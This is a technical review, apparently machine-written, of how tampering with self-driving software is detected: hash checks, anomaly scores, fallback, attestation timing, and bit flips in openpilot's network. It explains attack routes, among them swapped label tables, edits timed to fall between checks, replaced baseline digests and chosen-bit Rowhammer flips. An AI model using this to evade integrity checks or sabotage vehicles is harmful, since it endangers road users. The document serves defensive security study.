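# Detecting tampering with self-driving software: integrity hashes, anomaly detection and fallback

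## Driving software, tampering and the two kinds of detector

In a self-driving vehicle, computers steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. Many times a second, the software reads cameras and other sensors, works out what surrounds the vehicle, chooses a manoeuvre and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Tampering is an unauthorised change to the software, its settings, the weights of its neural networks (the numbers set during training), the messages between its parts or the input to the vehicle's sensors. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software or hardware that raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack on a system. Some compare files or memory with a trusted version, while others compare the vehicle's behaviour with a model of normal driving.

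### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, take a chain of separate modules as the standard design: perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Two engineers at the University of Arizona, Tsai and Hariri, in *Intelligent Obstacle Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles Under Security Threats*, write a shorter chain as a formula:

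I → O → D → C

Perception turns the sensor input I into a set of objects O. A decision module turns the objects into a driving decision D, and a control module turns the decision into a command C. Perception also depends on internal parameters θ, which include detection thresholds and the table of object labels.

Suppose the car approaches a junction with a stop sign and its camera records a frame. A neural network finds the sign in the frame, and for each object the perception module outputs a bounding box, a class, a confidence score and a distance. The network uses class numbers, and a table in a configuration file translates each number into a label such as "stop sign". The decision module receives "stop sign, 20 metres" and outputs a decision to stop, which the control module converts into a brake command. The command travels over the CAN bus, the network that connects the vehicle's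 control units, to the computer that operates the brakes.

If someone swaps two entries in the configuration file, the number for a stop sign can translate to "speed limit" and vice versa. The camera still works, and the network recognises the sign with the same confidence as before, but the table returns the wrong label. Every module after the table works correctly with the label it receives, so the decision module finds no stop sign in its input and the car drives across the junction.

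Tsai and Hariri, who staged a stop-sign attack of this kind on a small laboratory car, note that such changes do not set off conventional sensor alarms. They scored the swap at 6.7 out of 10 on a scale adapted from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way to rate software weaknesses by ease of attack and harm. Tampering with the detection threshold so that the software misses real objects scored 9.0. The swap scored lower partly because they judged it harder to carry out, so its score is a poor guide to the harm it could cause at a junction.

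Some self-driving cars have no label table because their developers train one network to go from camera images to a driving path. Zhang and colleagues leave this design out of their survey. The swap has no direct equivalent in these cars, but an attacker could still alter their weights, memory, messages and commands.

### Where an attacker can falsify the chain

An attacker can mislead driving software without changing any of its files. Stickers on a road sign can make the neural network misread it, even though the camera records the sign accurately. Aiming a laser at the camera lens or broadcasting false satellite signals falsifies the sensor output instead.

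False sensor input often never affects the brakes. Zhang and colleagues stress that a sensor error does harm only if it persists through fusion (the combining of several sensors) and every later module. Their example is a ghost car, which an attacker creates by firing false returns at a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A ghost less than five metres ahead would trigger hard braking at once, but modern sensors make it hard for attackers to place one that close. It is easier to create a ghost that moves at medium range over many frames. The later modules then amplify the error. The tracking module tracks the ghost as a persistent object, the prediction module extends its path into a near collision, and the planner brakes hard.

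The model weights sit on disk as one large file, and changing them can make the network miss stop signs specifically. At start-up the computer copies the weights into working memory, so an attacker can alter that copy without changing the file. Configuration files are smaller and easier to edit, and much of the software's behaviour depends on them. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes open-source stacks whose behaviour also depends on launch files, parameters and the renaming of message channels. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), a study of weaknesses in the open-source driving software Autoware, notes that an attacker might also supply false maps and calibration files.

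An attacker can also target the messages between modules. Autoware runs on ROS 2, a framework in which modules publish messages to named topics and other modules subscribe to them. The attacker in *LLMSec-AV* can publish to any topic within reach, and can delay or suppress a stream. In the stop-sign case, the attacker could send the decision module an object list that omits the sign, without changing any file on the car.

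The last target is the command sent to parts such as the brakes. The designers of the CAN standard did not have security in mind and left out authentication, as *ShadowAuth* (2022) explains, so one compromised control unit exposes the whole bus to attack. Even if perception is flawless and the planner orders a stop, the brakes can then receive a different command. In *Enabling Real-Time Restoration of Compromised ECU Firmware in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Dafoe, Singh and colleagues distinguish injecting messages from gaining a lasting foothold, and write that the most reliable way to gain a foothold is to put malicious code into a control unit. This is an attack on stored software rather than on messages, so a different detector can find it.

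Regulators know about most of these routes. UN Regulation 155, the vehicle cybersecurity rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, has an annex of threats that manufacturers must consider, including fabricated control software, falsified parameters for key functions such as brakes, malicious CAN messages and manipulated sensor information. Under the annex, the vehicle "shall" verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives from other vehicles and roadside equipment, whereas measures to detect malicious internal messages "should be considered".

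### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash function takes input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, the function that Tsai and Hariri use, returns 256 bits whether the input is a ten-line configuration file or a model of several gigabytes. The same input always gives the same digest, and in practice changing any bit of the input changes the digest. Two inputs with the same digest must exist, since there are more possible inputs than digests, but nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

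For an integrity check, the manufacturer computes the digest of each important file while the software is in a trusted state and stores it in a protected place as the baseline digest. The car later computes the digest again, and if the two differ, the detector raises an alarm. Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, apply the check to model weights and to configuration files, including detection thresholds and the label table. Swapping "stop sign" and "speed limit" in the label table changes a few bytes, so the digest no longer matches the baseline and the check detects the change without using any information about road signs.

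A match proves only that the bytes just read equal the trusted bytes, not that the software behaves well. If the trusted version had the labels the wrong way round, every later check would still pass. UN Regulation 155 lists a similar threat, in which someone corrupts the software before an update while the update process works as intended. A match also doesn't cover files that aren't on the list, and checking the file on disk doesn't verify the copy in memory unless the detector hashes that too.

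A hash check also depends on the program that computes the digest and reports the result. An attacker who controls that program can make it report a match every time. Attestation partly addresses this by having the device prove to a separate verifier what software it holds, ideally using hardware that the attacker cannot rewrite.

A hash mismatch shows that the bytes differ, but not why. A worn memory chip, or a legitimate update missing from the baseline, triggers the same alarm as an attack.

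### What an anomaly score measures

An anomaly detector needs no trusted copy of the software. Tsai and colleagues define one in general terms. They start from the set of all driving events and divide it into normal and abnormal events, with no overlap. A representation map then turns each event into a pattern, in practice a list of measurements such as speed, steering angle and distance to the nearest obstacle. The detector holds a model M of the patterns that normal driving produces. For each new sample s, a function f gives an anomaly score between 0 and 1:

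D(s) = abnormal if f(s, M) > T, and normal otherwise

T is the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

The model M can come from machine learning, physics or both. With a physical model, it is natural to score the residual, which is the difference between the model's prediction and the sensor reading. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared should slow to 8.5 metres per second after half a second. If the speed sensor reads 9.8, the residual is 1.3, and the detector has to determine whether a wet road could explain the difference or whether something has falsified the sensor reading or the brake command.

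Tsai and colleagues consider the method's main strength to be its ability to detect previously unseen attacks, and its main difficulty to be building an accurate model of normal behaviour. Their definition helps explain this difficulty. Normal and abnormal events do not overlap, but their patterns can, because the map from events to measurements discards information. If a normal event and an abnormal one produce the same pattern, no choice of f or T can separate them.

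With the label swap, for example, the car crosses the junction at a steady speed, the wheels turn as the motor commands, and the camera delivers sharp images. The car's speed, steering and braking match ordinary driving on a road without a stop sign, so a detector that monitors only those quantities has nothing to flag. A detector that also compares the labels with a map of known stop signs might catch the swap, but only if its designer had thought to include that check.

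UN Regulation 155 lists software altered "but no operational effects" among the possible effects of an attack. A hash check flags such a change the next time it runs, but an anomaly detector may never flag it because there is no odd behaviour to score.

### Counting errors and measuring delay

Each sample that a detector judges is either normal or part of an attack, and the detector either flags it or does not. That gives four outcomes:

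| | Detector flags the sample | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack sample | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| Normal sample | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The false-positive rate is the share of normal samples that the detector flags, FP / (FP + TN). The miss rate is the share of attack samples that it fails to flag, FN / (FN + TP). Many papers report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Raising the threshold T never raises the false-positive rate and never lowers the miss rate.

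Precision is the share of flagged samples that belong to an attack, TP / (TP + FP). It depends heavily on how common attacks are in the data. Suppose a detector catches every attack sample and also flags 1% of normal samples. On a test set of 1,000 attack samples and 1,000 normal ones, it raises 1,010 flags and its precision is 99%. On a road with 100 attack samples among a million normal ones, it raises 10,100 flags, of which about 1% are real. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily driving. An operator would want to know the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

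Detection delay is the time from the start of tampering to the alarm. For a hash check, it depends mostly on the check interval, the time between checks. If an attacker edits the file at a random moment, the delay is half an interval on average and a full interval at worst, plus the time the computation takes. With a check every five seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour can travel about 70 metres before the next check begins.

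The swapped labels do no harm until the car nears a stop sign, so a five-second delay in detection is harmless when the next sign is a minute away but too long when the sign is already in view. An anomaly detector is at a disadvantage here because the car's behaviour does not change until the sign appears. Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, examined 203 articles on anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles and found that researchers mostly used five measures, none of which accounts for delay: recall, accuracy, precision, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the false-positive rate.

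### Accidents, attacks and what follows an alarm

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. In tampering, someone causes the condition on purpose. The detector often cannot tell the two apart. Solaas and colleagues point out that anomaly detection also picks up worn components and human error.

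The difference matters more for the defence. A second sensor of the same type is good protection against accidental faults, which aren't aimed at whatever would do the most harm, but an attacker who knows the sensor can blind both. Tsai and colleagues reject plain sensor redundancy for this reason, and their design calls for different types of sensors and algorithms as well as spare copies. An attacker can also try again after a repair.

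Fallback is what the vehicle does in place of normal operation after an alarm. Switching off the driving computer is rarely a good choice at speed, since it may leave a moving vehicle with nobody steering. The vehicle may instead slow down, hand control to a person, pull over, or keep driving on a backup module, a trusted second component that takes over from the compromised one. When it cannot continue its trip safely, it seeks a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state with a lower risk of a crash. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, caution that this is the least risky state available in the circumstances and may still be unsafe.

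A backup module is useful only to the extent that it is separate from the module it replaces. If both use the same tampered label table, the backup will also mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign.

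## Hash checks on a small self-driving car

The University of Arizona group tested the hash check on a QCar 2, a one-tenth-scale car that Quanser sells for teaching and research. Its onboard computer, an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, handles both perception and decision-making. Tsai and Hariri ran the first study, and Tsai and colleagues extended it in their 2026 chapter. The experiments in both start after the break-in, when the attacker can already edit files on the Jetson while the car drives.

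Speed scales with the size of the car, so the QCar at 1.2 metres per second represents a full-size car at 12 metres per second (43 km/h).

### From a mismatch to the backup module

The QCar finds stop signs and pedestrians with YOLOv8, a widely used neural network for detecting objects in images. The defence works as follows:

1. A protected place holds the baseline digests of the YOLOv8 weights and configuration files. The earlier study also covers the scripts that run the perception software.
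2. While the car drives, the Jetson computes the SHA-256 digests again at a fixed check interval and compares them with the baseline.
3. As long as they match, the primary perception module keeps running.
4. If they differ, the software logs the time and switches to a backup perception module that the researchers verified beforehand.
5. It then overwrites the altered files with trusted copies.
6. When the digests match again, the primary module resumes.

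The car keeps driving on the backup module's output, without restarting or making an emergency stop. It should still stop for signs and pedestrians.

Restoring the files does not remove the attacker. A malicious program that is still running can edit the label table again as soon as the primary module is back, and the car then uses the wrong labels until the next check. If checks run every five seconds and repairs take milliseconds, a persistent attacker could keep the wrong labels in use nearly all the time, even though the log would show repeated successful detections. Tsai and colleagues tested the system against repeated tampering without a restart, but an attacker who tampers again immediately after every repair is a harder case. It would be safer to leave the backup module in control until someone has found out how the attacker got in.

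The chapter also leaves unclear how long the backup module drives. Under the procedure above, the fallback ends once the digests match, and the chapter reports a restoration time of 0.002 seconds. Yet in one run the car was still using the backup module when it reached a stop sign ten seconds after the attack.

### Perfect detection and failed missions

In one test, Tsai and Hariri drove the car at 0.5 metres per second and tampered with the stop-sign configuration after about 15 seconds. The car stopped at signs at around 40, 50 and 60 seconds with the defence running, but drove past them without it.

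In another test, on the physical car, the researchers changed only the "stop sign count" threshold, from 5 to 100. Its name suggests that this is the number of camera frames in which the network must detect the sign before the car brakes. If so, the wait would grow from half a second to ten seconds, because the physical QCar processes about 10 frames per second. The network would still recognise the sign in every frame, but the car would pass it before the count reached 100.

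Their overall results were:

| Measure | With defence | Without defence |
|---|---|---|
| Successful missions | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0% |
| Traffic violations per kilometre | 5.56 | 16.67 |
| Average time to a violation | more than 10 s | 2.1 s |

The improvement in mission success is too large to be due to chance, but thirty runs leave the true success rate uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

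The violation figures are weaker evidence. They exactly match the rates for three violations and one violation over 180 metres, so they may rest on only a few events. They also fit poorly with the mission results, because failed missions fell tenfold while violations per kilometre fell only threefold. Tsai and Hariri label these metrics "estimated".

They also varied the speed and the type of object, with five trials per condition. The car still handled stop signs easily, but at 1.75 metres per second, which represents 63 km/h, it avoided the pedestrian in only one trial. This result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the mechanism performs reliably up to 1.8 metres per second.

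In the 2026 chapter, by contrast, Tsai and colleagues detected every change. They drove the car at 0.5 to 1.75 metres per second with check intervals of 1, 3 and 5 seconds, and tampered five times under each condition.

The two results are compatible because they count different things. In the chapter, a success means that the check noticed the edit. An edited file stays edited until the next check, any edit changes the digest, and nobody in these experiments attacked the checker or the baseline. The check was therefore bound to find every edit at any speed, and the 100% confirms that the program works as designed.

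An alarm counts as a detection even if it comes after the car has hit a pedestrian. For the mission to succeed, the alarm has to come early enough, the backup module has to take over and recognise the pedestrian, and the brakes have to stop the car in the space that remains.

Tsai and Hariri suspect the check interval and suggest adjusting it, since their preliminary results showed a strong link between update rate and stability. They also mention motor delays. At 1.75 metres per second, the car covers 17 centimetres between two camera frames, so it might fail to avoid some pedestrians even when its software is untouched. Repeating the test at the same speed without an attack would separate the two causes.

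The chapter's driving test doesn't settle the matter. The car was travelling at about 0.33 metres per second. The researchers tampered with its software at 10 seconds, and it stopped correctly at a sign at 20 seconds. That left time for two checks even at the longest interval in the study. In a harder test, the tampering would happen one second before the car reached the sign.

### Where the 0.030 seconds come from

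Tsai and colleagues report that the system detected a malicious change 0.030 seconds after it began, which is hard to reconcile with checks that run every few seconds.

If a check starts every T seconds and takes h seconds to compute, the delay for a change at a random moment is:

average delay = T/2 + h

worst delay ≈ T + h

For a small network, h is a few hundredths of a second at most, so the detection delay depends mostly on the interval between checks. The average delay should be about 0.5 seconds with checks every second, 1.5 seconds with checks every three seconds and 2.5 seconds with checks every five. The chance that a check catches a randomly timed change within 0.030 seconds is at most 3% with checks every second and 0.6% with checks every five.

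The likely explanation, inferred from the timing of the test, is that some check intervals lined up with the attack, which the researchers injected at 25.00 seconds. If checks ran every 1 or every 5 seconds from time zero, one was due at exactly that moment, and the delay would have been little more than the hashing time h. With a three-second interval, the nearest checks would have been at 24 and 27 seconds, and the delay would have been about two seconds.

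The 0.030-second figure fits this reading because it is a plausible time for hashing a small object detector once. Dhekne (2026) measured 0.032 seconds for a SHA-256 check of a 10-megabyte file using *Modelstamp*, a Python tool that checks model files before loading them. Alternatively, an event such as a write to the file may have triggered the check. Tsai and colleagues mention event-driven checks as an option for full-size vehicles. If the check was periodic, 0.030 seconds is close to the best case and a poor guide to the delay to expect in an attack.

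The earlier study is harder still to interpret. Tsai and Hariri also injected an attack at 25 seconds, and report detection in 0.001 seconds and recovery in 0.002. A fast processor core can hash about one megabyte in a millisecond, and the weights of even a small detector are larger than that. The detection time may therefore cover only hashing a configuration file, or only comparing two digests. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the system detects and recovers from attacks in under 0.2 seconds.

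The paper also doesn't give a clear unit for the interval. It mentions both an "update rate" of 5 and an "update interval" of 5. This could mean five seconds, as in the later chapter, or five camera frames, which is half a second at the physical car's frame rate. It could also mean five checks per second, an interval of 0.2 seconds, which would match the figure of "under 0.2 seconds". A check is due at 25 seconds under all of these readings.

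There is some evidence that the test did not combine five-second checks with randomly timed attacks. The undefended car committed a violation after 2.1 seconds on average. If that time was measured from the attack, a five-second check would have come within 2.1 seconds only about 42% of the time, and the defence could hardly have saved 27 of 30 missions. In that case, either the checks were more frequent or the attacks tended to come shortly before a check. Injecting the attack at a hundred random times and publishing all the delays would settle the question.

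### A formula for the odds of a successful defence

Tsai and Hariri also propose a formula for the probability that the car behaves correctly. They start with the probability P_atk that an attack happens during a stretch of driving:

P_res = (1 − P_atk) + P_atk · P_def

The car gets through if no attack happens, or if one happens and the defence works. The probability that the defence works is a product of four factors:

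P_def = η · exp(−λt) · (1 − μv) · δ

- η (eta) is the effectiveness of the hash check under ideal conditions.
- exp(−λt) shrinks as the detection delay t grows. The constant λ (lambda) sets how much each second of delay costs.
- (1 − μv) shrinks as the vehicle's speed v grows, because a faster car leaves less time to react. The constant μ (mu) sets how strongly speed matters.
- δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the object and the type of attack. It is lower for stealthy attacks and for critical objects.

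With the invented values η = 1, λ = 0.1 per second, μ = 0.2 seconds per metre and δ = 1, a car moving at 0.5 metres per second with a delay of half a second has a P_def of 0.95 × 0.90, or 86%. At 1.75 metres per second and a delay of 2.5 seconds, P_def falls to 0.78 × 0.65, or 51%.

The directions are sensible, but nobody has validated the formula. Tsai and Hariri leave that to future work with larger datasets. Their experiments would not be enough to determine its three constants and the separate δ for every pairing of object and attack.

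The formula's shape is also questionable. Above a speed of 1/μ the third factor turns negative, which makes no sense for a probability. The formula also treats delay and speed as separate penalties, whereas the danger depends largely on their product, the distance the car covers before the alarm. Finally, it assumes that each extra second of delay lowers the probability by the same proportion. In reality a delay does no harm unless it lasts past the point where the car must start braking, after which the car cannot stop in time.

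The overall figure, P_res, can also be high simply because attacks are rare. If attacks hit one stretch of driving in a thousand, P_res is at least 99.9% even with no defence. And unlike the failure rate of a brake pad, P_atk is not a stable frequency, because an attacker chooses when to strike.

### Changes that come and go between checks

All of this assumes that the altered file stays altered. An attacker can also change the label table, let the car run a stop sign, and then restore the original table. If this happens between two checks, the digests match at both checks.

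Such a change doesn't need to last long. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026), a study on the same model of car, tested a visual pattern that stops the network from detecting a stop sign, and varied how long the pattern was active as the car approached. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials when the pattern was active for half a second, 90% at one second and 100% at three seconds. A hash check can't detect a pattern in the scene, but a software edit with the same effect would presumably need to be active for about as long.

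If checks run every T seconds, a randomly timed change that lasts d seconds, where d is less than T, has a d/T chance of being present during a check. A one-second change would escape checks that run every five seconds 80% of the time. An attacker who knows the schedule can escape every time by fitting the change between checks.

This problem is well known in attestation. The device usually hashes its memory in response to a verifier's request, so malware can erase itself when it detects the request. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) proposes that the device measure itself on a schedule instead. Each measurement contains the time, a digest of the memory and an authentication code computed with a secret key. The verifier collects the stored measurements later.

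There are thus two intervals, T_M between measurements and T_C between collections. Shortening T_M gives malware less time to enter and leave between measurements, while shortening T_C lets the verifier detect an infection sooner. In the worst case, malware that arrives just after a measurement and stays goes unreported for roughly T_M + T_C. The latest measurement is on average T_M/2 old when the verifier collects it.

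The measurements can sit in ordinary, unprotected memory. Malware can delete them, but it can't forge them without the key, and a gap in the record is a sign of tampering. The clock needs protection, because otherwise malware could turn it back, delete the measurement that shows its presence, and have the device take a clean one for the same time slot after the malware has left.

Malware that comes and goes between two measurements still escapes detection. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device derives from its secret key so that malware can't predict the next measurement. On the QCar, this would prevent an attacker from timing an edit to avoid the checks, but a one-second edit would still have a good chance of going undetected if checks were five seconds apart on average.

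Checking more often soon takes up a lot of processor time. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020) give an example of a small chip in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) They assume that the fastest malware needs one million processor cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself. The chip needs 3.6 million cycles to hash 4 kilobytes of program memory. To catch all malware of this kind, it can run its normal program for at most one million cycles between checks, so it spends almost 80% of its time checking.

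RATA instead records changes as they happen. A small piece of hardware monitors program memory and, at every write, stores the current time in a region that no software can alter. The attestation covers this region, so the verifier can check both what the memory contains now and when it last changed. If the last change is later than the last authorised update, someone has tampered with the device, even if every byte is back in place. A second version needs no clock. The hardware instead stores the verifier's latest challenge, a unique number that the verifier can match to a date.

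RATA also lets the device hash the short time record instead of the whole memory when the verifier already knows the memory's contents and only needs proof that they haven't changed. On a chip with 8 kilobytes of program memory, this takes about 50 milliseconds instead of one second (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*).

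RATA would not carry over directly to the Jetson, because it is designed for tiny chips that run programs straight from program memory, and its guarantee covers only executable code. A label table or a set of weights counts as data, so a car would need the same kind of write record for its model and configuration files. RATA also reports tampering only after the event. The verifier would learn that someone had altered the label table at 14:02, which would help an investigator but would not stop the car from running a stop sign at 14:03.

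Some of the same researchers later built hardware that blocks the change. In *CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022), a monitor resets the chip if anything other than the trusted update routine tries to write to program memory, or if code outside that memory starts to run. The software can then be changed only through an update that the verifier has authenticated. This avoids the race between attacker and checker, but a reset is far more drastic in a moving car than in a remote temperature sensor.

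### Checks at boot, on loading, on reading and at intervals

The QCar checks at intervals, but a vehicle can hash its software at other moments too.

Secure boot checks each program before it starts. The first code to run is stored where an attacker can't change it. It verifies the next program, which then verifies the one after. wolfSSL, a maker of encryption software, describes such a chain on a smaller Jetson computer, where the firmware verifies the boot program, which verifies the Linux kernel. Secure boot detects an operating system that was replaced overnight, but not a change made ten minutes into the trip. It covers the driving model only if the designers extend the chain that far.

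A check on loading happens when the driving software opens its model file. Some common Python formats for model files can execute code as they load, so Dhekne's tool finishes the check before the program unpacks the file. An attacker may still swap the file between the check and the load. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that such a gap arises when the main processor verifies a model and then sends it to the graphics processor (GPU), which runs it. They propose hashing the model on the GPU itself.

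Hashing the whole of a large file on every read would be far too slow. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that the computer cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one. It then combines neighbouring digests in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one digest, the root, remains. Only the root needs protection. To verify one block, the computer hashes it and combines the result with the neighbouring digests on the path up to the root.

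A 20-gigabyte file split into 4-kilobyte blocks has nearly five million blocks but only 23 levels of hashes above them, so each read requires one block hash and 23 tiny ones. Linux offers this kind of check for read-only disk partitions, called dm-verity. It closes the gap between checks for anything the software reads from disk, so a label table that an attacker changes for one second would fail the check on the first read.

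The benefit of checking a file's hash on every read depends on how often the software reads the file. Driving software typically reads the model weights once, at start-up, so checking them on every read amounts to checking them when they load. Editing the weights file after that has no effect until the next restart, which gives a periodic check plenty of time to find the change. But an edit to a label table that the software rereads during the drive takes effect at once. None of these file checks detects changes made to the weights only in memory.

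A sensible design would combine these checks. Secure boot protects the program that does the checking, a check on loading covers the weights, and a hash tree covers files that the software reads while driving. Periodic checks would then mainly catch edits that the other checks have not yet detected.

### Hashing a driving model of 20 gigabytes

The time needed to hash a model is its size divided by the hashing throughput. The QCar's network is small, and a compact object detector is only a few megabytes. A driving model with ten billion parameters at two bytes each would be 20 gigabytes.

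Throughput depends on the processor and the software. Dhekne's Python tool managed about 0.32 gigabytes per second. *snaproot* (2026), a system for verifying files, reached about 0.8 on a server processor with special instructions for SHA-256. Texas Instruments (2023) lists 8,705 megabits per second, or 1.09 gigabytes, for four cores of a processor that it also sells in an automotive version. wolfSSL measured 1.10 gigabytes per second on a single core of the smaller Jetson. The times in this table follow by division:

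| Measured on | Throughput | 6 MB detector | 20 GB driving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python tool (Dhekne) | 0.32 GB/s | 19 ms | 62 s |
| Server processor (*snaproot*) | 0.8 GB/s | 8 ms | 25 s |
| Automotive processor, four cores (Texas Instruments) | 1.09 GB/s | 6 ms | 18 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano, one core (wolfSSL) | 1.10 GB/s | 5 ms | 18 s |

These times are optimistic for a car. Dhekne measured them with the file already in the computer's memory, and reading it from a slow disk would add to the time. The hash check would also have to share the processor with the driving software.

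Checking the small detector every second takes up half a percent of one core, at 5 milliseconds per check. One core can't check the large model every five seconds because a single check takes 18 seconds. If the core hashes the large model continuously, an edit takes about 18 seconds to show up on average and 36 at worst. The worst case occurs when the attacker changes a byte just after the hash function has passed it, so the current round ends with a match and the mismatch appears only at the end of the next one.

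Splitting the model into pieces speeds up detection, even with no extra computing power. If each piece has its own baseline digest, the system raises the alarm as soon as it next checks the altered piece, after 9 seconds on average and 18 at worst.

Hash trees also allow the use of much faster hardware. Each step of SHA-256 depends on the previous one, so extra cores don't speed up a single digest. The blocks in a hash tree are independent, so a GPU can hash thousands of them at once. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a language model of 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Their GPU version authenticated models up to 269 times as fast as their processor-based baseline. In a car, however, the GPU is busy running the driving model, and hashing reduces the time available for that.

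Tsai and colleagues accept that a full-size vehicle with dozens of software modules probably can't hash everything frequently. They suggest checking only safety-critical files, staggering the checks, and triggering them on events such as an update or a program restart. Checking a large model in full when it loads, then rechecking it slowly one piece at a time, would fit that advice.

### Who can change the baseline digest

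A hash check compares a file's computed digest with a stored one, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the stored digest can pass the check. In Dhekne's tests, the tool rejected a model file when she changed only the file, but accepted it when she also replaced its unprotected digest.

Adding an authentication code, which only the holder of a secret key can compute, partly solves this problem. The tool then rejected a replacement file that had no code or a code made with the wrong key. It still accepted a forgery made with the right key. It also accepted an older file with its own valid code, because the code doesn't show whether a version is current. An attacker could therefore restore an old release of the driving software with a known weakness.

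In the QCar experiments, Tsai and colleagues keep the baseline in "a protected location". How secure this is depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can edit a configuration file with ordinary user rights may be unable to change a baseline that belongs to the administrator, but one who has taken over the operating system can rewrite any baseline the system can write to, stop the checking program, or make it report a match.

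The solution is to anchor the check in hardware that the operating system cannot override, known as a hardware root of trust. In the designs that Carpent and colleagues build on, the code that computes the measurement is stored in read-only memory or protected by hardware-enforced secure boot, and no other software can read the secret key. A car could use such a component to sign or store the baseline digests. It would also need a version counter that only increases, to block old releases, and an independent control unit that treats a missing check as an alarm.

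This kind of root of trust protects against software attacks. Carpent and colleagues assume that attackers can alter the clock only by physical means, and RATA and CASU do not guarantee protection against invasive hardware attacks. This is a large exception for a car, which is parked most of the time and whose owner may want to change the software. Researchers have broken a hardware root of trust in a production car.

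## Bit flips in a driving model's memory

Even a well-protected baseline digest covers only the files that the checker reads, but the network runs from a copy of its weights in working memory (DRAM). If a bit in that copy changes, the file's digest still matches, but the car drives with altered weights. A restart would load clean weights and erase the evidence. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about hardware roots of trust, which can authenticate a model as it loads but don't guarantee its integrity while it runs.

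Bits in DRAM sometimes flip by accident, for example when cosmic radiation strikes a chip. An attacker can also cause flips with Rowhammer, in which rapid, repeated access to some rows of memory cells makes charge leak from neighbouring rows. The attacker's program doesn't need write permission for the memory it changes.

### What one bit is worth

Many networks store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, five hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten hold the mantissa, which sets the digits. For a weight of 0.5, the effect of a flip depends on where it lands:

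| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. If one weight is 32,768 and thousands of others are smaller than 1, the large weight's product dominates the sum, and later layers compute from the result.

Networks on small computers often store weights as 8-bit integers instead, which range from −128 to 127. These have no exponent, which limits the damage from each flip, but flipping the highest bit still changes the weight by 128. A weight of 5 becomes −123, one of the largest in the layer by magnitude.

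Most bit flips have almost no effect, because a network has millions of weights and most of their bits are low-order. An attacker therefore has to know which bits matter, and can work that out in advance with a copy of the model.

### Two flipped bits in openpilot

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues looked for such bits in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai. Its neural network, Supercombo, estimates the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path to drive. Their method, STAFI, selects two bits and flips them when the car is already close to the vehicle ahead or to the edge of its lane.

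The experiments used openpilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. They covered four traffic scenarios and five kinds of fault, such as unwanted acceleration or steering to the left, with 20 runs of each combination, or 400 in all. The car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. A "forward-collision hazard" means the car got closer to the vehicle ahead than the safe following distance, whether or not it then crashed.

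| Flipped bits | Forward-collision hazard | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Two random bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 13.9 s |
| Two chosen bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% | 6.5 s |
| Two chosen bits, chosen time | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% | 3.6 s |

When both the bits and the moment were chosen, an accident occurred after 5.1 seconds on average. The two hazard rates add up to more than 100% because some runs had both hazards. Choosing the bits mattered far more than choosing the moment. It raised the lane departure rate from 1% to 68%, and good timing added another eight percentage points. Nearly all the damaging flips were in sign and exponent bits.

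The averages combine faults with very different effects. When the flips made the car steer right, it left its lane in every run, and the first hazard came after 1.3 seconds on average. A person is supposed to supervise openpilot at all times, but 1.3 seconds is very little time to notice and correct a swerve.

The attack also worked on a newer openpilot version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. In a smaller test with acceleration faults only, the car broke the safe following distance in 35% of runs and left its lane in 50%.

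Zhao and colleagues simulated the flips by changing the weights directly, so they tested the effects of a flip but not whether an attacker could cause one in a car. They chose two flips because standard error-correcting memory (ECC) can't correct them. ECC stores check bits alongside each small block of data, and the usual code can correct one wrong bit per block but can only detect two.

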